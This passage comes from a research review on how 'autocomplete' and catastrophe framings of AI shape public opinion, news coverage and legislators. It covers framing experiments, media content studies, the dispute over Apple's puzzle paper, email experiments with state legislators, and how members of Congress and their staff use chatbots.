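The two versions made the same claims about what the systems could do. Replacing "thinks" with "computes" but keeping a sentence about AI's "runaway success" changes the style and leaves any overstatement or understatement of AI's abilities in place. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that human-like verbs do much harm by themselves, at least in one sitting, but it doesn't test either of the two framings.

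### The nearest thing to a test of "just autocomplete"

Experiments on the deflationary framing are scarce. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented language models as machines that "simply predict what word comes next", another as tools, with tips on using them, and the third as companions. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions.

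The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But people who watched the machine video credited models with about as much mind as people who watched no video. If "it only predicts the next word" makes people think less of AI, the effect should have appeared here. The machine video made people like language models more, with an average rating of 4.98 against 4.48 for those who saw no video, and made them more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

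In August 2025 the researchers showed the same videos to a new group of 604 people and added a test in which participants answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI system that was sometimes wrong and sometimes contradicted itself. In one reply, Theta stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have completely banned diving there. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen.

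The machine video did make people warier of contradictions. Across all groups, agreement with Theta fell from 85% when its reply was consistent to 62% when it was inconsistent. Among people who watched the machine video, agreement fell from 87% to 57%. This supports the argument that describing AI in mechanical terms protects people from trusting fluent nonsense. The "parrot" label was originally meant, in part, to provide that protection.

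The video is a seriously limited test of the deflationary framing, though. It described next-word prediction accurately but then concluded that language models are "increasingly transforming our society, business, and daily lives", which is the opposite of what the deflationary framing implies. The survey also covered mental capacities such as free will and memory, but not practical abilities such as finding flaws in software. Only about 270 people watched the machine video in the two experiments combined, compared with 10,800 participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

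Most existing experiments can show only that opinions changed. When headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of the danger, for example, those ratings may have become more or less accurate. To test properly for distortion, researchers would tell some people that AI is overhyped autocomplete and then ask them about abilities that have already been measured, so that their answers could be checked.

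### Stronger and weaker warnings

Claims about danger have changed readers' opinions more readily than differences in wording alone. Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of readers articles about catastrophic risks, one of which included the warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, these 97 people had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Surprisingly, given what they had read, the results on their views about losing control of AI were inconclusive.

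The evidence of a change on society was very strong, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, but that figure measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The researchers also compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. The questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the change on safety testing may come from the questions.

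Opinions shifted much more after a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion on extinction. Their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. The audience had chosen to attend, and even before the talk its median was at least five times the 5% or 10% that AI researchers gave in surveys by AI Impacts. The study had no comparison group, and some attendees may have changed their answers to be agreeable after hearing the speaker. Field's experiment on AI experts did use random assignment, and no reading changed their opinions by much.

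Warnings can also make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that tried to change their opinions. A short general warning beforehand cut the chatbot's effect by 48%. Adding information about that particular chatbot's motives made no further difference.

A message can change people's opinions without getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, the campaigners most worried about extinction have a practical reason to draw attention to present harms, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

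Few experiments measure whether descriptions of AI change support for regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites one by Heinrich and Witko, in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Its own analysis of a 2023 American survey found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favour slowing AI development or banning some systems. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, also found more support for regulation among people who considered AI a high risk.

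These surveys can't show that fear causes support for regulation. Someone who already distrusts big companies might, because of that distrust, both rate AI as riskier and want more rules. Even if the link were entirely causal, small changes in perceived risk would have small effects on policy preferences. If each extra point of perceived risk added half a point of support for regulation, headlines that raised perceived risk by 0.25 points would raise support by 0.125 points.

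### How large the effects are

The experiments used different scales, so the table shows each change as a share of the scale's full range.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | Catastrophe headlines or none | AI's capability to cause catastrophe: +0.25 on 1–5 | 6% |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Companion video or the other groups | Mental capacities: +0.36 on 1–7 | 6% |
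| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Tool video or companion video | Trust in outputs: +0.46 on 1–7 | 8% |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Machine video or none | Positive feelings: +0.50 on 1–7 | 8% |

These shifts are modest, and they are the clearest ones, since many other comparisons detected no shift. A change of this size would not turn someone who was sure that AI is harmless into an activist. Small average shifts could still matter in a close vote, or if the effects of repeated messages added up.

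### Whether the effects last

Nobody knows how long these effects last, because the researchers questioned people in the same session as the reading or video. Chen and colleagues found the companion video's effect again nine months later, but in different people, so the result doesn't show whether the original viewers' beliefs lasted. Some of the effect may fade within minutes. People who watched the companion video and then worked with Theta credited language models with less cognitive ability than people who only watched the video.

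A single-session experiment can't show how far repeated exposure would move readers, because that depends on how much of each shift lasts. Suppose a weekly article moves a reader's rating by 0.25 points, and the reader keeps a fraction r of the accumulated shift from one week to the next. The total then approaches 0.25/(1 − r). It levels off at 0.5 points if half the shift survives each week, and at 2.5 points, more than half the length of a five-point scale, if nine tenths survives.

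The calculation also assumes that the reader sees an article every week and that all the articles agree. Survey participants have to read what the researchers give them, while most people can skip an article about AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much this can matter, using opinions on economic policy rather than AI. In the experiment, which had 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of persuasion by chatbots, since a chatbot can't force its users to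 discuss politics. The gap could be smaller for descriptions of AI, because people may see news about AI more often than the chatbot's users brought up economic policy.

Experiments can also understate the influence of a framing. In a 2024 study, the control group read no headlines but had already heard about AI for years, so the comparison measured only the effect of five more headlines. If stories about killer robots or clever parrots had shaped opinion by 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI levelled off, an experiment a year later would miss most of their effect. Outside experiments, people also hear opposing messages, which may cancel out or may teach them to distrust everyone who talks about AI. A field experiment on state legislators, covered in a later section, came closer to these ordinary conditions.

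Beliefs about AI also change outside the laboratory, and not always in step with the technology. Chen and colleagues measured ten of the same capacities in both of their experiments. The average rating for the cognitive ones, such as reasoning and knowing things, fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, even though language models improved a great deal in those nine months. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the systems, but they also selected the two groups of participants slightly differently.

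## Studies of news coverage and political speech

Experiments can measure how a few headlines affect a reader, but how much that effect matters depends on how often people see such headlines outside a laboratory. To find out, researchers have to count framings in very large numbers of articles and speeches, and their results depend a good deal on how they count.

### Three ways to count framings

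The oldest method is hand coding. Researchers define each framing, read the texts and label them. Usually at least two people label the same sample so that the team can see how often they agree. High agreement can be misleading when a framing is rare. If two coders each picked 10% of articles at random and labelled them "about catastrophe", they would agree on 82% of all articles (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so careful teams report a measure that corrects for chance. Human coders notice irony and context, but they can't read very large collections, such as five million tweets.

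Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used a program to count tweets about AI that had an "ethics" frame. The program counted a tweet if it contained at least one word from a list ranging from "privacy" and "bias" to "fear" and "threat". Schiff then labelled 1,000 public tweets by hand to check the program. Of the tweets it flagged, 96% were about ethics (its precision), but it found only 70% of the tweets that were about ethics (its recall). Its total of 242,804 ethics tweets was therefore too low, and the true number was probably about 333,000 (242,804 × 0.96 / 0.70).

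Word lists also inflate the figures for long texts. Suppose each word has a 0.3% chance of being on the list. A 30-word tweet then has a 9% chance of containing at least one listed word, while a 1,000-word article has a 95% chance. This helps explain why 90% of the New York Times articles in Schiff's study counted as about innovation, compared with 19% of public tweets. The innovation list included ordinary words such as "change", "potential" and "rise".

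Language models can judge a whole passage instead of single words. To test how reliable their labels are, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The error rate was 5% for detecting humour, but for classifying ideology and frames, the task relevant to this section, it exceeded 65% with some models and settings.

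Labelling errors distort comparisons most when they affect one group of texts more than another. Suppose two newspapers each give 20% of their AI coverage to catastrophe, but one writes plainly and the other ironically. If a model recognises 90% of the first paper's catastrophe articles and 70% of the second's, the measured shares will be 18% and 14%, even though the true shares are equal.

Human labels are the best protection against such false findings. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers would have reported a non-existent effect about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. But they would also miss more real effects with such a small sample. Newer models probably label better than those of 2025, but in these tests the type of task mattered more than the model's accuracy.

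### Catastrophe is a small part of AI news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 31,252 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. The articles came from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. About 40% reported some harm or risk. Another 27% reported an effect of AI but no negative one, so they were presumably about benefits. The remaining 33% reported no effect on people or society. This last group may include many company announcements, which the researchers did not count separately.

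These shares are approximate. The researchers read 300 of the articles themselves and found an effect in 77% of them, whereas GPT-4o found one in 67% of the full collection. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so GPT-4o probably missed some effects. The researchers could also download only 17.5% of the articles on their list, partly because of paywalls, so the results mostly describe free news.

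The table shows how many of the American articles on harms mentioned each kind of harm. An article can appear in several rows. "Left" and "right" cover only outlets that a media-rating site places clearly on one side.

| Kind of harm | All US outlets | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, inequality, culture and environment | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
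| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote the most about discrimination, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives, for example by chatbots with left-leaning training data. When left-leaning outlets covered discrimination, they wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour.

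A further category covers extinction, loss of control and ordinary malfunctions. In each country, at most 21.4% of the articles on harms mentioned anything in it. Only 39.6% of all the articles reported a harm, so at most about 8.5% of AI coverage (0.214 × 0.396) mentioned anything in this category, and extinction and loss of control accounted for only part of that. Readers in those years saw much more about jobs and misuse than about extinction, which is evidence against the distraction hypothesis but doesn't refute it.

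Both framings appeared within this category. Left-leaning outlets wrote about what the systems lacked, such as a "real moral compass", while right-leaning outlets wrote about "existential catastrophe". Allaham and colleagues give these as examples and do not say how common they were. Readers did not necessarily absorb these framings, since by 2026 polls found liberals more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity.

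Media researchers use the term "standing" for who gets to speak about an issue, which counting risks does not reveal. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker studied standing in Swiss, German, British and American news from the two years before ChatGPT's release, combining hand coding with software that picks out names. The hand coding matters because a list of names does not show whether the reporter trusts an expert or mocks them.

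Time magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, which gives a rough idea of whose views journalists seek out, included 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) coded Time's interviews with the people on the list by hand and compared them with the views of 330 Americans. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulation and saw more benefits. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the talk of regulation is meant to deflect attention from making money. That may be true of some, but what people emphasise in interviews isn't enough to establish their motives.

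### Apple's puzzles and the headlines about them

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which supporters of the deflationary framing often cited. The researchers tested "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be adjusted. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

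Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. At about eight disks the models began to fail, and with larger stacks their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point they also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help.

Shojaee and colleagues call their puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks" in their limitations section. But they suggest in their conclusion that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and their title, "The Illusion of Thinking", is stronger than that. So some of the exaggeration that followed began with the researchers.

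Journalists varied in how much they added. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) asked whether such models can reason and answered, "Sure, up to a point." Tangermann's much bolder headline, *Apple Researchers Just Released a Damning Paper That Pours Cold Water*, went on to name "the Entire AI Industry" as the target. A Wall Street Journal columnist, quoted in Mind Matters' *Is tech hype starting to get deflated?*, wrote that the paper's title "says it all", but the title went well beyond the data.

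The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the paper showed that the industry had "wildly oversold" its models. The headline of his opinion piece, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, omits the size of the puzzles. The models could solve the small stacks of disks that a child can, and few children would complete the 255 moves needed for a larger stack without a mistake.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published a rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, at most five pairs can cross, yet the Apple team tested larger groups and marked the models wrong for failing.

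Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on output length rather than on reasoning. A full solution for 15 disks would take some 330,000 tokens, at about ten tokens per move, but the main models tested could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked the models for a short program that would print the solution, they nearly always succeeded.

This reply overreached too. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and by the reply's own arithmetic the models had room to list the moves for at least 12 disks, so the limit can't explain why they failed at eight or nine. Lawsen says they chose to stop early. Also, writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and a model that can write out the method as code may still be unable to carry it out.

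Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, settled part of the dispute by repeating two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable river crossings, the model got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat but struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that length was not a problem, but performance still dropped at around eight disks.

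Only the paper's result about reliability still holds. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 255 moves without an error only about 8% of the time (0.99^255 ≈ 0.08). Marcus's claim that the paper undermined the idea that models "reason reliably" was therefore defensible for the models of the time. Anyone who inferred that such systems could not do hard intellectual work was proved wrong the following month, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

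The argument is easy to trace from the laboratory to the opinion pages, but not from there into politics. A legislator might read only the headline and decide that AI is overrated, but the record would not show this unless the legislator mentioned it. To study this step, researchers have to look at many politicians at once.

### The metaphors people choose

*From tools to thieves* analyzes more than 12,000 metaphors for AI that a nationally representative sample of Americans provided over 12 months. The researchers grouped the responses into 20 common metaphors and used language models to score how human-like and warm each response made AI seem. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%. Around the same time, about half of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, so people who describe AI warmly may still worry about it.

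Human-like metaphors also appear on more than one side of the policy debate. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software that groups words by meaning to analyse millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They describe three debates: whether AI is a passive tool or something like a mind, whether to speed up or slow down its development, and whether engineers design its abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge as systems grow. A study that placed every text on a single scale from dismissal to hype would therefore misclassify people who regard AI as a mindless tool but want to slow its development.

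### Whether politicians follow the public

Schiff's study is the most direct test of whether politicians take up the public's way of talking about AI. It covers 2017 to 2019 and compares 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff looked for ethics, innovation and "competition" frames, the last mostly about rivalry with China, and tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. Interest in AI was growing everywhere, which would make any two groups seem to influence each other, so Schiff used a statistical model that removes trends.

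A rise of one standard deviation in the public's weekly tweets about AI was associated with about 1.5 extra tweets from Congress, or 22% more than usual. The increase was 20% for tweets about innovation, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, though the last two were not clearly different from zero. When Congress tweeted more, the public tweeted only about 2% more. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI, but only when people discuss AI in general or its economic promise.

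The second half of that conclusion is weak because the estimates for innovation and ethics are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The public may have had some influence on ethics that 1,477 tweets were too few to reveal. The timing weakens the first half, because the main effect appeared within a single week, when one news event could have prompted both groups. In a second model, which used tweets from earlier weeks, the public accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. People who tweet with #AI are also unrepresentative of voters in general, and are probably younger, more educated and more often male.

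The share of Congress members' AI tweets that used an ethics frame rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the public's tweets must have driven most of Congress's growing interest in ethics, perhaps campaign groups, academics or the press.

However, the study provides little evidence about the two framings of capability. It classified both tweets calling AI a threat to jobs and tweets calling it a threat to humanity as ethics, and its word lists contained neither "superintelligence" nor "extinction". Adding those words would be easy, but someone would still have to read the results, because senators who dismiss the risk of extinction use the word too.

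Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland in *When Politicians Talk AI*. Talk of AI surged in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, mainly because legislators talked more about ethics and regulation. National differences remained, with American legislators stressing defence and Singapore's stressing innovation and the workforce. These differences suggest that neither of the two global framings had taken over political speech.

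The European Parliament came to discuss AI more, but Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the narratives in its documents remained largely the same from 2020 to 2024, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German research institute CAIS. Members kept describing AI as something that governments can control through coordinated rules, a framing that treats it as neither trivial nor all-powerful.

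These findings fit poorly with the complaint in Keller's *Beyond the Buzz* (2024) that politicians simply repeat the industry's language. Keller cites speeches by President Biden and by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Terms such as "artificial general intelligence" did pass from companies into hearings, but Keller does not count how often this happened or show that it affected the content of any law.

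Texts can rarely show whether a framing influenced a policy decision. They record which framings were present and which came first, but a transcript looks the same whether a politician adopted a phrase because it was persuasive or picked it to defend a decision already made. Political language and law can also be only loosely connected. Between 2020 and 2024, lawmakers made a major change to the European Union's AI Act by adding rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, while the European Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed.

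## What legislators know about AI and what moves them

A field experiment can reveal more about influence than transcripts can, because researchers randomly vary what politicians receive in their ordinary work and record how the politicians respond. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports one that involved nearly every state legislator in the United States.

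### Six emails to 7,300 legislators

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, Daniel Schiff, who also did the study of tweets, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators. Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

The six emails combined three kinds of message with two subjects, competition and ethics. The narrative email on competition told the story of the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the one on ethics told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition system. The expert emails gave neutral facts and came with fact sheets. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website.

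Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%. (Their summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), reports a narrative effect of 30%.) Legislators of both parties engaged as much with ethics as with competition.

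These are relative increases, so the absolute effects depend on how many legislators engaged with the control emails. If 5% did, facts would raise engagement to 6.4% and stories to 6.7%, a difference of three legislators in every thousand. With about 2,400 legislators receiving each kind of message, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about seven in a thousand. The experiment therefore suggests that neither had a large advantage, and it gives no reason to think that stories work better than facts. Some of the gain over the control emails may also come from the links, since a busy legislator has little reason to click on a think tank's home page.

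Research at Penn State in a different field, substance use, also found that policymakers were more likely to engage with emails when the senders shared their own experience of the issue (Brennen, 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*).

### From a click to a vote

Schiff and Schiff measured clicks and webinar attendance rather than opened emails. Opens would have revealed very little, because people open an email before reading it, and in many offices an aide opens it. A click at least shows interest in the contents, and attending a webinar takes up part of a working day. But neither shows how the legislator voted or what they came to believe, since someone who thinks AI is a fad might attend to collect objections.

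Attention still matters, because a bill needs a sponsor who has noticed the problem. The experiment is good evidence that a vivid story can attract attention as well as a fact sheet can, even on a technical subject. It doesn't show that stories mislead legislators, since a true story about a wrongful arrest may be a good introduction to facial recognition. It also doesn't test the deflationary and inflationary framings, because the narratives and the expert information both treated AI as an important subject for lawmakers, and the stories were about China and policing rather than stochastic parrots or superintelligence.

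Some legislatures were much easier to reach than others. Those with more staff and money engaged more, while some legislatures meet for only a month a year. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law also engaged more, which suggests that outside groups have the most influence early, before legislators have settled views.

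The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes an experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer that measured an outcome closer to lawmaking. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills picked at random. Legislators became more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing on it. This is encouraging for experts, though a meeting with someone who works for a caucus is very different from an unsolicited email. A similar experiment on AI bills could compare an accurate briefing with one that calls AI "autocomplete" or a coming superintelligence, and record which bills the legislators then supported.

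### What officials said before and after ChatGPT

Schiff and Schiff later surveyed the legislators they had emailed, from December 2021 into early 2022. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports that 129 offices in 44 states responded, a response rate of just under 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond.

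Seventy-three percent of respondents chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the view that its benefits were tremendous and its risks fairly easy to address. The parties hardly differed on this (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans), and 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. Support for "careful management" of AI was 96%, but this is less informative because hardly anyone would oppose it.

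The parties differed more over remedies. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation. Only 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Republicans also thought it much more important to listen to private companies than Democrats did. On specific questions about ethics or economic competition, legislators in both parties were about equally willing to listen to academics.

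*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) surveyed elected officials in counties, towns and cities shortly before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Local officials' views | 2022 (524 people) | 2023 (504 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
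| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

These changes are too large to be chance. Support for regulation rose so much among Republicans that the gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the obvious one is ChatGPT. The officials could have been reacting to the chatbot itself, which would be a response to evidence, or to the alarming or excited things people wrote about it. The survey can't separate the two, so it doesn't show whether framing distorted the officials' views.

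Only 30% of the officials surveyed said they knew enough to make decisions about AI in their position, and 52% said they did not. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers, which seems reasonable for officials such as county commissioners.

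Both surveys are now historical evidence. They predate the systems that the rest of this debate is about, and neither included members of Congress.

### How a change of description changed a bill

Jacobson and colleagues also followed four AI measures through state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. In these cases, the description of the problem seems to have affected the law.

In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents denied that the bias existed or called it theoretical, and one called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The sponsor, a Republican, then shifted to transparency, arguing that people should at least be able to "see inside the black box". The bill narrowly got out of committee, and after an amendment the legislature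 passed it unanimously.

The better description may not explain the votes, because the amendment also weakened the bill by removing the requirement to show that the software was free from bias. Part of the support came from the American Bail Coalition, whose industry stood to lose if software replaced cash bail.

Two Colorado laws make a better comparison, because the stricter one got more Republican support. In 2021 a bill on AI in insurance pricing, which supporters presented as a measure against discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. A year later a bill that paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools won over some of the same opponents. Its supporters raised discrimination as only one of several problems. No academics had testified on the insurance bill, which ten insurance associations opposed or wanted to change radically. Six academics supported the facial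 recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. Because the description, the experts and the lobbying all differed between the two bills, nobody can say which mattered most.

Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their cases can't show how often a description causes a bill to fail. The disputes they record are mostly about race and the burden on business. AI's capability, the subject of both framings, seems to have played a much smaller part.

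### Members who don't use AI and staff who do

By 2026, legislators could easily try AI, but many had not. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), an Axios article, reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. "Heavens no," said Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he had ever used it.

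Two dozen people are about 4% of the 585 members of Congress and governors, so this count can't show how many of them don't use AI. But an anonymous Republican senator told Axios that the number of colleagues who use AI was "not very high". Some members may also use it without noticing. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's only experience with AI was the text that appears when he searches on Google, and Senator Susan Collins said that AI "pops up on my phone occasionally".

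Legislators' staff use chatbots far more than legislators do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, describes aides who use chatbots to write speeches, sort constituents' letters and draft amendments. One aide pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of a defence bill, including the words "Claude responded". Legislators who have never used a chatbot may therefore still read chatbot output every day.

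Official rules allow much of this. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, about half of which are in use, and also permits ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its staff may not give chatbots sensitive information about constituents or let them finalise legislation. Most staff said they didn't know the rules, and nobody the reporters asked knew of either chamber formally punishing anyone for breaking them.

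The Senate approved three chatbots for official work in March 2026. The memo, printed in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, made Copilot Chat available to all employees and allowed Gemini and ChatGPT with a licence. It recommended Copilot for "routine Senate work" such as editing documents and preparing talking points, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. FedScoop noted that the Senate's full AI policy is not public. NPR reported that Senate offices may not use the more advanced tools that senators are debating.

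### Does using AI improve a legislator's judgement?

Critics quoted by Otterbein and colleagues think that politicians can't grasp how fast AI is changing, or what it might do, unless they use it. They have a point. A search summary has to appear almost instantly and cost almost nothing, so it is a poor guide to what a system can do in 12 hours of work on a physics problem. Senator Tim Kaine said he was familiar with only one AI tool, which summarises email chains and often gets them wrong. Anyone who judged AI by that tool alone would badly underrate it.

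However, the non-users quoted by Axios do not sound dismissive. Pallone calls AI a "dangerous technology", and the anonymous senator thought unfamiliarity had made several colleagues react against AI. The critics could still be right, because a person can think AI is dangerous and still underestimate what it can do. To test their claim, someone would have to ask legislators about abilities that researchers have already measured and compare the answers of users and non-users. Even then, legislators who are interested in AI might be more likely both to use it and to know about it. Representative Don Beyer, for example, prefers Claude and also went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning.

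Evidence from the public gives little reason to expect that using AI is enough to correct people's views of it. Concern about AI barely changed as chatbot use spread, and working with Theta, an unreliable AI system, lowered some people's ratings of language models' cognitive abilities. What people learn from using AI depends on which system they use and what they ask it to do.

Pallone and Kaine reject the idea that legislators need to use AI. Pallone said in a statement that "you don't need to do drugs like heroin" to know that the law should regulate them. Kaine has read a lot about AI and trusts his own judgement more than the technology's. Legislators routinely write rules for nuclear reactors and cancer drugs without personal experience of either, and drafting a press release with ChatGPT would teach a senator almost nothing about whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Senators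 also can't try a model that a company keeps to itself, as Anthropic did with the one that proved VP ≠ VNP.

The comparison with heroin has a weakness, though, because heroin's effects don't change from year to year, so a legislator can rely on old reading. A senator who read carefully about AI in 2024 and then stopped would now be badly out of date. Regular use is one way to notice changes, but up-to-date briefings could also keep legislators informed.

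Heavy use of AI could also bias people's judgment of it. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and says it is "kind of like you can sit there and talk to an expert", though he adds that it may not be completely correct. Users may gradually come to trust a fluent and usually correct chatbot more than they should. An aide who sees AI manage a budget spreadsheet every week may instead come to think of it as office software and find warnings about loss of control absurd. Neither effect is inevitable. Senator Elizabeth Warren uses ChatGPT to look up demographic data and still proposes stricter laws for technology companies.

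Heavy use may also create a conflict of interest, because congressional staff rely on chatbots made by companies that Congress may regulate. One Republican aide told the Post that a subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the members' questions. The article gives no sign that the suggestions favoured anyone, but a slanted list of witnesses would be hard to spot, especially for a member who had never used the tool that produced it.

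## Hearings and bills from 2023 to 2025

Legislators also learn about AI from witnesses, and anyone can compare the official record of that testimony with the laws that follow. Four disputes between 2023 and 2025 left good records of what officials heard about AI's abilities and what they then did.

### Three witnesses at the Senate

On May 16, 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and the AI critic Gary Marcus. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records a different combination of opinions from each witness.

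| Witness | What AI can do | What Congress should do |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | GPT-4 is "a tool, not a creature", but far more powerful systems may follow | License models above a threshold of capability |
| Marcus | Current systems are unreliable and hard to control, and human-level AI is not close | Review systems before mass release, as with new drugs, and create a cabinet-level agency |
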